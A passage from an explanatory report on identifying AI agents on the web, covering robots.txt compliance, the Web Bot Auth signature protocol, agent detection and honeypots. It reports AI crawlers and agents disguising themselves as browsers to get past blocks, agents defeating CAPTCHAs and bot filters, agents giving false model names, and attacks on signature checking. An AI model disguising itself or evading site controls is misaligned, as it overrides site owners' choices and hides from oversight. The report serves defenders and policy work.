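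The team bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in each site's robots.txt file, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content. When the firewall blocked the declared bot, the team observed requests from a client that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and the addresses and networks kept changing. Using machine learning and network signals, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity, in addition to 20 to 25 million under its declared name.

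The team repeated the test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped. When the team removed the ban and served a block page instead, it stopped again, and no unnamed client followed.

Perplexity denied the accusation, saying that its declared requests were fetches for users, not scraping, and that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a service that rents out browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also complained that Cloudflare had not explained its method. According to Dataconomy, a Perplexity spokesperson said that Cloudflare's screenshots showed "that no content was accessed".

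The Browserbase explanation might account for the millions of daily requests, because outsiders can't check how Cloudflare attributed them. It is less convincing for the test on new domains, because Cloudflare controlled those sites and knew what they contained. Even if Perplexity's account is right, some of its requests probably arrived without its name, since TollBit (2025) says browsers rented from Browserbase typically present themselves as ordinary Chromium visitors.

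Perplexity's argument about user-driven fetches also addresses only part of the accusation. It could justify fetching a page that robots.txt disallows, but not returning under a browser's name after a site has blocked the bot's declared name.

### How often bots comply

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of compliance. In early 2025 they gave one busy university website four versions of robots.txt, for two weeks each. The first was the site's usual file, and the others were progressively stricter. The researchers scored each bot by the share of its behavior that followed the rules. Under a total ban, this was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

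The average score was 0.62 when robots.txt set a 30-second delay between requests, 0.31 when it limited bots to one part of the site, and 0.26 when it banned them entirely. The first score overstates compliance, because many bots already left 30-second gaps before the rule took effect. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never fetched the file.

Individual bots differed widely from these averages. Under the total ban, GPTBot, ClaudeBot, ChatGPT-User and Amazonbot all scored a perfect 1. PerplexityBot scored 0.20 and Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, 0.03. Clients that gave only the name of a common tool, such as HeadlessChrome or Python-requests, scored about 0.01. Many operators use the same tools, so no particular operator's reputation suffers when such a client breaks the rules. ChatGPT-User was inconsistent, scoring only 0.13 when the file left one part of the site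 open. The results come from one university's site, which may not be typical, and from before OpenAI changed its policy.

Chen and colleagues measured user-triggered fetches between September and November 2026. They asked each service about pages on their own sites and put a different tag in each web address, so they could tell which company had sent a request regardless of the name the bot declared. Anthropic's software had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no such request from ChatGPT-User.

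xAI's software identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 different addresses, spread over about 1,260 networks, so a site owner couldn't single it out by address either. Chen and colleagues could not have recognised a robots.txt request from xAI, because that file's address carried no tag. Their sites also allowed all bots. The study therefore shows who reads the file, but not who would obey a ban.

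Following robots.txt is a different problem when a user tells a general-purpose agent to collect a page. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) gave six AI models a tool for fetching pages and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that forbid it. With a plain instruction, five of the models almost never refrained, and the sixth, Grok, refrained for 11% of sites. Claude Opus 4.6 refrained for 40% of sites when reminded to comply with robots.txt and the terms of use, and for 86% when the prompt included both texts and a strong legal warning.

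This is weaker evidence about robots.txt than it first appears. Only 602 of the sites banned scraping in the file itself, and the rest did so only in their terms of service. The researchers also counted a file as a ban if it named an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot, although under RFC 9309 that line would not apply to an agent with a different name. The models often read robots.txt. In about 70% of the violations where a model gave a reason, it had found no ban in the file and disregarded the terms of service. An operator who wants an agent to follow robots.txt would do better to build the check into the fetching tool than to leave it to the model.

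Studies can also differ on what counts as a violation. Search Engine Journal notes that TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's policy. TollBit's count can therefore include requests from ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI no longer promises will follow robots.txt.

### Proposals for truthful names and AI preferences

In a later post, *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, Romm and Hufnagel of Cloudflare propose five principles for AI bots, one of which is that bots should identify themselves truthfully. For now, a bot would do this by sending its official user-agent string from an IP address that its operator has published. They admit that this method is flawed and want cryptographic signatures, such as those of Web Bot Auth, to replace it. They criticise xAI because its bot did not identify itself, and Anthropic because, at the time, it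 published its bots' names but gave sites no way to verify them.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this principle. It sells bot management, and its customers can block AI crawlers or charge them for access much more easily when the crawlers identify themselves. But the idea is older than these products. RFC 9309 already recommends that a crawler's name appear in its user-agent string and that the string describe the crawler's purpose. Some lawmakers now want to legally require the string to be accurate.

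Site owners can lack a useful choice even when a bot identifies itself truthfully. Googlebot gives its real name, but Google uses the pages it collects for both ordinary search results and AI-written summaries. Romm and Hufnagel point out that the Google-Extended opt-out covers only training, so an owner who wants to stay out of the summaries has to leave search altogether or limit the excerpts that Google shows. They therefore also propose that each bot have a single declared purpose.

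An IETF working group has been drafting a shared vocabulary that would let site owners state in robots.txt how others may use their pages. It was still a draft when Romm and Hufnagel wrote. A separate IETF draft on good crawler behavior, which recommends that crawlers identify themselves in the User-Agent header, had expired by the time Chen and colleagues cited it in late 2026.

Another idea under discussion is to send the site owner's preferences in a header with each page. Every client would then receive them, including an agent that identifies itself as Chrome and never reads robots.txt. The agent's operator could still ignore them, and the site owner would have no direct way to see how the page was used.

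## Cryptographic proof of which bot is calling

When a request arrives under a known bot's name, a website can check the name in two older ways, both of which rely on the source address. The first is to compare the address with a list the bot's operator publishes. In March 2026, Google introduced the name Google-Agent for the agents it hosts, which browse and act for users, and it publishes the IP ranges they use. A request that carries that name but comes from another address is probably fake.

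The second is the reverse DNS check, confirmed by a forward lookup, that defenders can use on scanners. An impostor can't pass it because they can't make someone else's domain point to their address.

Both checks work well for a company that crawls from its own fixed addresses, but many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company owns those addresses and lists them as its own, and the agent's operator lists them too. As Meunier and Major explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), little ties the operator's list to the company that actually rents the machines. If the operator gives up a machine, its address can pass to another customer, whom sites will trust until someone corrects the list. Reverse DNS rarely helps, because the cloud company controls it and usually assigns a generic name. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and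 expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous holder.

Reverse DNS and published address lists can't identify an agent running on the user's own computer. A request from Perplexity's Comet browser comes from the user's home or office connection, so reverse DNS returns the internet provider's name or nothing. Perplexity couldn't sensibly list that address as its own, because it would be vouching for every other device on the connection. Office networks and VPNs put even more people behind one address, and Cloudflare notes that sites already block legitimate visitors by mistake for this reason.

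An operator could also agree on a password with every site its agents visit, but Meunier and Major consider this impractical for more than a few sites.

### How Web Bot Auth works

With Web Bot Auth, the site checks a digital signature, so the source address no longer matters. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the current draft, dated 1 September 2026. It applies an existing standard for signing parts of web requests, HTTP Message Signatures, to bots:

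1. The operator makes a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures and stays secret. Anyone can use the public key to check them.
2. The operator publishes the public key on its own domain, in a file at the fixed path "/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory".
3. For each request, the agent's software signs chosen parts with the private key and names the operator's domain in a header called Signature-Agent.
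4. The site fetches the public key from that domain, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature and its expiry time.
5. The site applies its own policy, such as admitting the agent, slowing it down or refusing it.

The operator and the site need no contact beforehand. For an operator at agents.example.com, the key file might look like this:

```
{"keys": [{
  "kty": "OKP",
  "crv": "Ed25519",
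  "kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "use": "sig"
}]}
```

The "x" field holds the public key, and "kid" holds a fingerprint calculated from it. (This is a public test key from the draft, so a real site should reject it.) Here is an invented request from the same operator's agent, which is looking for a flight. The line numbers, and the line breaks within the Signature-Input header, are only for reading:

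```
1   GET /flights?from=LIS&to=OSL HTTP/1.1
2   Host: airline.example
3   User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) [...] Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
4   Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example.com"
5   Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
6       ;created=1789376535
7       ;expires=1789376835
8       ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
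9       ;tag="web-bot-auth"
10  Signature: sig1=:q8Zt[...]Bw==:
```

- **Line 1** asks for a page of flights from Lisbon to Oslo, exactly as an unsigned request would.
- **Line 2** names the site.
- **Line 3** is an ordinary Chrome string. The agent can keep it so that pages display properly, because its identity is now in another header.
- **Line 4** gives the domain that publishes the key. The label "sig1" connects this header to the signature in line 10.
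- **Line 5** lists the signed parts: the method (GET), the site's name, the path (/flights) and the domain from line 4.
- **Lines 6 and 7** give the times of creation and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature dates from 09:02:15 UTC on 14 September 2026 and lasts five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours.
- **Line 8** is the fingerprint of the key, in case the operator publishes several.
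- **Line 9** marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems use message signatures too.
- **Line 10** is the signature itself, shortened here.

To check the signature, the site rebuilds the text that the agent signed, using the request it received:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": airline.example
"@path": /flights
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example.com"
"@signature-params": [everything after "sig1=" in lines 5 to 9]
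```

If someone had changed the path to /bookings in transit, the rebuilt text would differ from the original and the check would fail. But "@path" leaves out everything after the question mark, so someone could change Oslo to Rome and the signature would still be valid. An operator can prevent this by signing the full address instead.

A signature check has three possible results: verified, invalid or unverified. Unverified means the site couldn't get enough information to decide, perhaps because the key file was unreachable. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified signature as one signal among others.

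Sites also have to store each key with the domain it came from. Suppose a site stores keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker signs a first request with a key from their own domain, and the site saves the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but puts agents.example.com in the Signature-Agent header. The site recognises the fingerprint, verifies the signature, and wrongly attributes the request to the company that owns example.com. That company has no way to notice, because the site never fetched its key file.

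### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the listed parts of the request, and that the domain in the Signature-Agent header publishes the matching public key. This is much better evidence of identity than a user-agent string. An impostor posing as GPTBot would need OpenAI's private key or control of its domain.

A valid signature identifies only the domain behind a request. Anyone can register a new domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures, so an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one domain and start again with another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. A site therefore learns little from an unknown domain's first valid signature. Signatures become useful once the site can connect new requests to that domain's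 earlier behavior.

A signature also doesn't show that an agent has good intentions. The cloud-browser service Browserbase wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but a site can check only which key signed the request. Cloudflare seems to have reached a similar view about the bots on its list of verified bots. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), it acknowledges that identity doesn't guarantee responsible behavior and introduces continuing checks on whether these bots follow robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests.

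Web Bot Auth mainly helps establish who operates a bot, which is one of the five things an identity can include. It can't establish that the client is an AI agent or that its stated purpose is true. The protocol doesn't identify the user, and Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to an individual because sites could use them to track that person.

They also warn against reading anything into a missing signature. Most web requests have none, so its absence doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. A site may still refuse unsigned requests, but it would turn away nearly all its human visitors unless it could recognise them another way.

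### Replayed requests and stolen keys

Anyone who obtains a signed request can resend it until it expires. Encryption hides the request from eavesdroppers, so a copy would more likely come from a server log or an intermediary that handles the traffic. The copy would work only at the site the request was signed for, because the signature always covers the site's name.

How much damage a copied signature could do depends on what else the operator signed. The draft requires only the site's name and the Signature-Agent value. An attacker who copied a signature covering only those could request any page on the site or submit any form. The signature in the sample request is much safer because it works only for GET requests to /flights, and only for five minutes. A site can also require a nonce, a random value that the agent uses once, and refuse any repeats. Its servers must then share a record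 of used values.

Signing a request's path and method doesn't protect its body, where a booking form would put the passenger's name and payment details. An agent that buys things should therefore add a hash of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove it from the key file and wait for sites to refresh their stored copies. One sample file in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a stolen key could keep working that long after its removal. A site that can't reach the key file must keep the keys it already has. This rule prevents a single outage from cutting off the operator's agents everywhere, but a thief who could keep the file offline might be able to use the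 stolen key for longer.

An AI agent that can read files on its own machine might also be tricked into revealing a signing key stored there. The operator can reduce this risk by signing requests in a separate gateway that the model can't read.

A key is harder to protect on a user's own computer. If Perplexity put one private key in every copy of Comet, any user could try to extract it and sign requests as Perplexity. Giving each user a separate key would avoid this, but it would make users easy to track. Signatures work much better for identifying agents that share cloud addresses than for identifying agents on home computers.

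### Many customers behind one agent

A cloud browser platform may serve thousands of people on the same day. If it signs all their requests with one key, a site can recognise the platform but can't tell a customer booking a flight from one testing stolen credit cards.

Cloudflare responded by adding a separate category, "signed agents", in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* describes these as agents that end users direct, that send requests signed by their platform, and that comply with a Cloudflare policy. Cloudflare's older programme, "verified bots", lists bots that it has vetted and that are open about who they are and what they do. Cloudflare's own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, is a signed agent but doesn't qualify as a verified bot, because its customers decide what it does. Cloudflare's URL scanner, which runs on Browser Rendering, does qualify as a verified bot. Cloudflare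 directs the scanner and gives it its own signature.

Separate signatures can therefore distinguish the services built on a platform. They don't distinguish the users of one service. The team behind reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for telling people from bots, raised this problem in July 2025 at IETF 123, a standards meeting in Madrid. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) sets out what the team wanted from a new protocol:

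- a pseudonym for each customer of a platform, so that sites don't penalise everyone for the bad behavior of a few;
- a way to tell an agent's operator that a particular visit was abusive;
- as later additions, a view of the whole chain when agents work through other agents, a way to distinguish agents built on the same platform, and support for agents in browsers and on people's own hardware.

The team said it did not want users' real identities. The current draft provides separate keys for different agents and a partial view of chains, but no pseudonyms for users and no way to report abuse.

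Cloudflare's Hashed User ID fills part of this gap, although it isn't part of Web Bot Auth and the agent doesn't send it. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare turns the username someone enters when logging in to a site into an identifier that is stable for that site, without storing the username. The site can then block one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare introduced the identifier as a tool against fraud, and in November 2026 its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* presented it as a remedy for shared agents.

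The identifier doesn't help with visitors who don't log in, which probably includes most people comparing flights. It also differs from site to site, which protects privacy but lets a user blocked by one shop move on to the next. Few sites can use it now, because Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* limits it to enterprise customers of its bot-management service, who have to turn it on.

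Cloudflare also wants agents to be able to prove whom they work for. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies, without naming its members. Cloudflare's paper mainly covers agents hosted away from the user's device and treats local agents separately.

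### Chains of agents

Suppose Alice's agent uses a cloud browser to open a page. The agent can sign the request first, and the browser can then sign both the request and the agent's signature. The site checks each signature against the signer's key. This shows that the browser passed on a request carrying a signature from Alice's agent.

The site doesn't learn that Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it, or that Alice did. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later document. The site can also follow the chain only as far as each participant signs. If a first agent asks a second one in plain language to find a flight, and the second agent writes its own web request, the site will see only the second agent's signature.

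An intermediary can also accidentally prevent the site from checking the original signature by rewriting a signed part of the request. The intermediary then has to sign the new request itself, without covering the earlier signature.

### A card with contact details and a purpose

A domain name doesn't tell a site whom to call or how many requests to expect. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a file in which the operator describes the agent. Kirazci works at Amazon and the other two at Cloudflare. An invented card for a security-testing agent might read:

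```
{
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/tester",
  "client_name": "Example Site Tester",
  "contacts": ["mailto:abuse@agents.example.com"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://agents.example.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "targeted-content": "Vulnerability scanning",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The "contacts" field is the most useful when something goes wrong. The "rate-expectation" field commits the agent to an average of one request per second and a maximum of five. The draft includes "vulnerability scanning" among its examples of what an agent may look for. The card can also give the agent's name for robots.txt, the robots.txt rules it follows, its user-agent string and a list of IP addresses.

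The card does for web requests roughly what RFC 9511's probing.txt file does for scans, but a signature also connects the card to the traffic. Its contents are still the operator's own statements. A site can check some of them, such as the request rate, against its logs, but not the purpose.

Some fields also fit agents badly. The "trigger" field allows only "fetcher", for requests that a user initiates, and "crawler", for autonomous scanning. An agent that starts with a user's request and then begins guessing addresses would fit both. Nearly every field is optional, so a card that contains only a name would be valid.

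### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the organisation set up a working group for it in October 2025 and gave the group until April 2026 to send a specification to the committee that approves standards. The group missed that deadline and still hasn't sent one. It has adopted Meunier and Major's text, which will expire on 5 March 2027 unless they update it. The Signature Agent Card is less advanced. Several details are still marked as unfinished, and its June draft expires on 12 December 2026.

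Companies are already signing their agents' requests, although the standard is not final. The first signed agents on Cloudflare's list were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Cloudflare also signs requests from its own cloud browser. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, naming agent.bot.goog as the domain, so a site that refused every unsigned request from Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* still describes the signing as an experiment, and Search Engine Journal reports that Google tells sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well.

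Most of the checking takes place at large intermediaries. Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it serves. StudioMeyer, a web agency, lists Akamai's bot-management service and Amazon's cloud browser for agents among the scheme's supporters. Site owners can also check signatures themselves, and Google's page has instructions for doing so.

Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth to recognise shopping agents registered with a payment network. A shop that accepts such an agent relies on the payment network's judgement as well as the signature.

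### Signatures for scans, tests and browsing

Web Bot Auth works only within web requests, so it can't be used in a bare port scan or an SSH login attempt. Some scanners then fetch a web page from the machines that answer, as Censys does under the name CensysInspect, and they could sign those later requests. A defender could then guess from the matching address and time that the earlier SYN packets came from the same operator, but the packets themselves would be unsigned.

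An agent running a security test can sign the requests it sends to a website, but not its attempts on a database or a remote-login service. A signature doesn't show that the site's owner agreed to the test, but it can help if the owner's security team notes beforehand that requests signed by agents.example.com belong to an authorized test between two dates. A night-shift analyst who finds someone probing for backup files could then check the signature and know within a minute whether to wake anyone. The agent would have to leave its requests unsigned if the test were meant to find out whether the analyst notices an intruder.

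Meunier and Major mainly had browsing in mind, and signatures work best for that use. Signatures also help when an agent drifts from browsing into testing. The purpose on its card would then be wrong, but every web request would still carry the operator's signature, so the site would know whom to contact and the operator could look up what its agent had done.

### The gatekeeper objection

Any site can check a signature, but its owner also has to decide which domains to trust, and few owners have time to research thousands of agents. Most will probably leave the decision to the company that filters their traffic. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that the standard solves a real problem but objects that Cloudflare's version makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". To join Cloudflare's list of signed agents, an operator has to submit a form and comply with the company's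 policy. If Cloudflare rejects an operator, that operator could lose access to many sites whose owners have never heard of it.

Being on such a list matters more as sites block more agents. In October 2026, Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* relayed a report from The Verge that sites were shutting out agents that work for users. Cloudflare, which sells tools that block bots, would also decide which bots get through.

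Supporters can reply that the protocol itself needs no central authority. An operator can publish its key on its own domain without permission, and a site can fetch that key directly. Guerreiro and colleagues would let anyone run a registry of agents, even as a text file in a public code repository. The working group's charter also tells it to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and an earlier version, *DRAFT Charter*, warned against new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers.

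Others want to reduce the need for named identities. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site recognise wanted traffic and limit its rate without tying a request to a particular sender. Intermediaries would then have less of a public record by which to judge an operator, but somebody would still have to decide which traffic is wanted. The same applies to Private Access Control Tokens, which are anonymous proofs that a visitor is a person or an authorised agent. Cloudflare is developing them with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Search Engine Journal observes that the project would also give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure that agents depend on.

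These replies answer the objection to the protocol but not to how companies use it. An open standard lets a rejected operator keep signing its requests and a site owner overrule the intermediary, but neither helps much if most owners keep the default settings. A requirement to sign would make this problem worse if the only practical way to comply were to join one company's list. A law or site policy could avoid that by accepting any valid signature from a domain with a working contact address and letting each site decide whom to admit.

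## Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

A site that wants agents to sign their requests has to detect the agents that don't. A law requiring agents to identify themselves has the same problem, because nobody can penalise an operator for omitting a label if nobody notices the agent. Research on detecting unidentified agents deals mostly with browsing and, to a lesser extent, with attacks on decoy servers. A bare port scan contains too little information for these methods to work.

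### Timing, connections, headers and behavior

The simplest evidence is the timing of requests. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website and had six agents visit it. Claude's agent sent requests quickly and at a steady pace, while ChatGPT's sent them in short bursts separated by long pauses. But timing also depends on the task and the network, and a pattern appears only after many requests.

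A site can also look at how the client sets up its connection. The client first sends an unencrypted message, called a Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods and extra features it supports. Programs differ in what they list and in what order, so this message often shows which software opened the connection. A tool called JA4 shortens it to a fingerprint that is easy to compare. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that most cloud agents had a fingerprint that no other tool in the study's tests shared. Agents on a user's own machine often had the same fingerprint as ordinary Chrome because they were controlling that browser.

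Some agents send request headers that contradict each other. In 93% of the requests that Kang and colleagues recorded from the agent framework AutoGen, the user-agent string named one browser and another header named a different one. A person's browser fills in both headers from the same information, so they normally agree.

Finally, the site can run a small script on the page that records clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used such a script to compare seven agents with 56 students. The students' mice left continuous trails, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted text into forms, and others typed it far faster and more regularly than the students did. A site gets this evidence only if the client runs the script, and a crawler that just downloads the page doesn't.

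### Laboratory results

Each of these studies trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled visits and then sorts new ones into groups. Some results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the classifier misses members of a group or wrongly includes other visitors. The comparison also includes *Proof-of-Agentness* because it has a test of this kind.

| Study | Visits | What the classifier had to tell apart | Result with all evidence | Did anyone try to blend in? |
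|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 180 by agents, 30 by people, 90 by crawlers | Six agents and people (crawlers only in the tests of single layers) | 100% accuracy | No |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 1,383 by 12 tools and the researchers themselves | Agents, older browser automation and people | 99.3% accuracy | Yes, two agents with "stealth" modes |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,000 by agents, 546 by students | Seven agents and people | F1 of 1.0 | No |
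| *Proof-of-Agentness* | 216 by agents, 432 by scripts, 72 by 12 people | Agents, scripts and people | 95.8% accuracy, averaged over four classifiers | Scripts posed as people or agents, but no agent posed as a person |

The 100% that Kang and colleagues report comes from behavior on the page, which reached that score on its own. Timing alone reached 85.7%, headers 82.0% and connection set-up 76.7%. From headers or connection set-up alone, the classifier never identified Gemini's agent, because its network traffic was almost identical to that of Claude's and ChatGPT's. The classifier also had data from complete visits. After three requests, its F1 score was only a little above 0.6, so a site that has to decide quickly would make many more mistakes.

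The 100% result may also depend partly on the test site, where every visitor had the same seven pages to work through. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. An ordinary site would not provide this clue. All 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so the connection and header results for "humans" may partly reflect that laptop.

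Wang and colleagues tested whether their classifier would work on a new task. They trained it on two of three tasks (booking a flight, shopping, and posting in a forum) and tested it on the third. When the classifier used only behaviour, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser and device details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the same machines appeared in training and testing, so the classifier could partly have been recognising the machines.

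None of the four studies tested a classifier on an agent missing from its training data. Such agents would appear all the time on an open site, and the classifier would have to assign each one to a category from its training data, possibly "human". Known agents also change, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools do so noticeably during a four-month study.

### Agents that try to blend in

The best evidence on disguise comes from Fayolle and colleagues, who switched on the stealth modes of two agents, Browser Use and Crawl4AI. These modes often made the agents easier to spot, because the altered settings were inconsistent with each other. The test covered two products as their developers shipped them, so it is much weaker evidence about an operator who studies a particular site's detector and keeps adjusting. Kang and colleagues expect that imitating all four layers would take a lot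 of effort, but they left testing this to future work. They also accept that their method could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

Recognising an agent in the data afterwards is also easier than blocking it when it visits. Fayolle and colleagues put seven common defences, including robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, on their test sites, singly and in two combinations. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all of them when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could still tell these visits from human ones when they analysed the full record.

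Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's two free controls for AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site. Six completed their tasks, though Cloudflare's paid products may be better at stopping agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because Manus identified itself. An operator whose agent is blocked for that reason has a good reason to stop identifying it. However, agents that identify themselves aren't always blocked. ChatGPT's agent, which sent signature headers in the study by Fayolle and colleagues, completed its tasks in this one.

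### Asking a client to show that it is an agent

*Proof-of-Agentness* describes a reverse CAPTCHA, in which a client must show that a language model is taking part, rather than that a human is. It is meant for services that accept agents but need to stop simple scripts from flooding them with junk.

The service fills in a private template to produce a report of several hundred words, then sends the client a question about it. In one example, the client has to find the values for two receptors in a 624-word laboratory report and say which is higher. The researchers gave the same 100 questions to eight models, which answered 96.5% correctly. The typical response took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the model. Average use was 1,647 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge for model use. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

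This test could keep scripts out of a service built for agents, but it does little to help a site find unmarked agents. An agent passing as a person has no reason to take it. Failing it proves nothing, since an impatient person would fail too. A correct answer shows only that a model helped with it. The client could then hand over to a script, and the service would still not know who operated the client.

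The study's other test, which sorted visitors by their behavior, is more relevant here. All four classifiers labelled every human visit correctly, but the test included only 24 such visits, made by four people. The classifiers' only mistakes were confusing scripts and agents. One classifier labelled 47 of 360 script visits as agents, which would matter if a rule applied to AI agents but not to ordinary automation.

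### Why a small error rate affects many people

Suppose a site receives 10,000 sessions, 2% of them from agents and the rest from people. Its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 200 | 198 |
| People | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 296 |

Of the 296 flagged sessions, 98 (about a third) belong to people. The detector is right about 99% of each group, but there are 49 times as many people as agents, so wrongly flagging even 1% of people produces many false flags compared with the number of agents. The share of flags that are wrong falls as agents make up more of the traffic. If agents made up 20% of sessions, the detector would flag 1,980 agents and 80 people, and only about 4% of the flags would be wrong.

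For only 1% of flags to be wrong in the original example, the detector could flag just 2 of the 9,800 people. None of the laboratory studies had enough human visitors to measure an error rate that low. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no mistakes on a sample of *n* people, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). For the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, that is 10%. At that rate, the site would flag 980 people along with its 198 agents. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on roughly 110 human sessions, which gives about 3%, but the real uncertainty is larger because several sessions came from the same student. It would take about 15,000 human sessions without a mistake to show that a detector meets the 1% target.

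Those sessions would also have to come from a wider range of people. Someone who moves around a page with the keyboard produces no mouse movements, and a password manager fills in a form almost instantly. A detector trained on students with ordinary habits might flag both as agents.

The laboratory results are good evidence that today's agents behave differently from people, but they don't show how often a detector would be wrong about a particular site's visitors. A site could estimate this by running the detector for a few weeks without acting on its flags, then checking them against visitors it already knows, such as long-standing customers and agents that sign their requests. The estimate would be better for people than for agents, because agents that sign may behave differently from those that hide. Without such a check, it is reasonable to ask a flagged visitor for more proof, such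 as a signature, but the flag is a poor reason to block them.

### Decoys for AI attackers

Honeypots avoid much of the base-rate problem because ordinary people have no reason to log in to one. Nearly all visitors are scanners or attackers, and the hard part is finding the AI agents among the scripts.

Reworr (2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*) set up deliberately vulnerable remote-login servers for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and planted instructions in them that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, counts a client as a "potential" AI agent if it follows these instructions and as "confirmed" if it also passes a timing test. In about three months, Reworr recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential agents. The latest totals on the project's dashboard (Palisade Research, *LLM Agent Honeypot*)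 are 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones.

That is about one potential agent for every 1.2 million interactions, but this ratio doesn't measure the share of attackers who use AI, because one script can produce thousands of interactions. The count also misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and newer models are good at spotting them. When Pasquini and colleagues planted a request for the model's name in 30 test attacks, no agent gave the real name. In every run they analysed, the agent recognised the request as a trick. But the agents did send 27 replies, so a planted instruction can still reveal that some agent is present. The dashboard's count is best read as a minimum, and nobody knows how far below the true number it is.

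Pasquini and colleagues' own honeypots ask for plausible paperwork instead. One decoy service releases passwords and keys only to a client that names its model and writes a few short work notes, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Models write such notes differently, and on two of these decoys, the declared name and writing style together identified the right model, out of 15, in 90% to 92% of attacks. A separate decoy identified the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, in 92% of attacks across four harnesses.

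The researchers also told agents running on six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification by declared name then fell from 95% to 8%, but identification by writing style was still correct 77% of the time. This is encouraging for defenders, but it comes from a single task. In the main tests, which covered all 15 models and several tasks, identification by writing style alone was correct only about half the time. All the test attackers were AI agents, so these figures don't show how well the decoys would distinguish agents from scripts or people.

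In a small trial on the open Internet, researchers used decoys to record real attack attempts. They identified one attacker as the model DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, a combination they had not tested beforehand. They describe such finds as sparse and give no total.

### Recognising an agent without knowing who runs it

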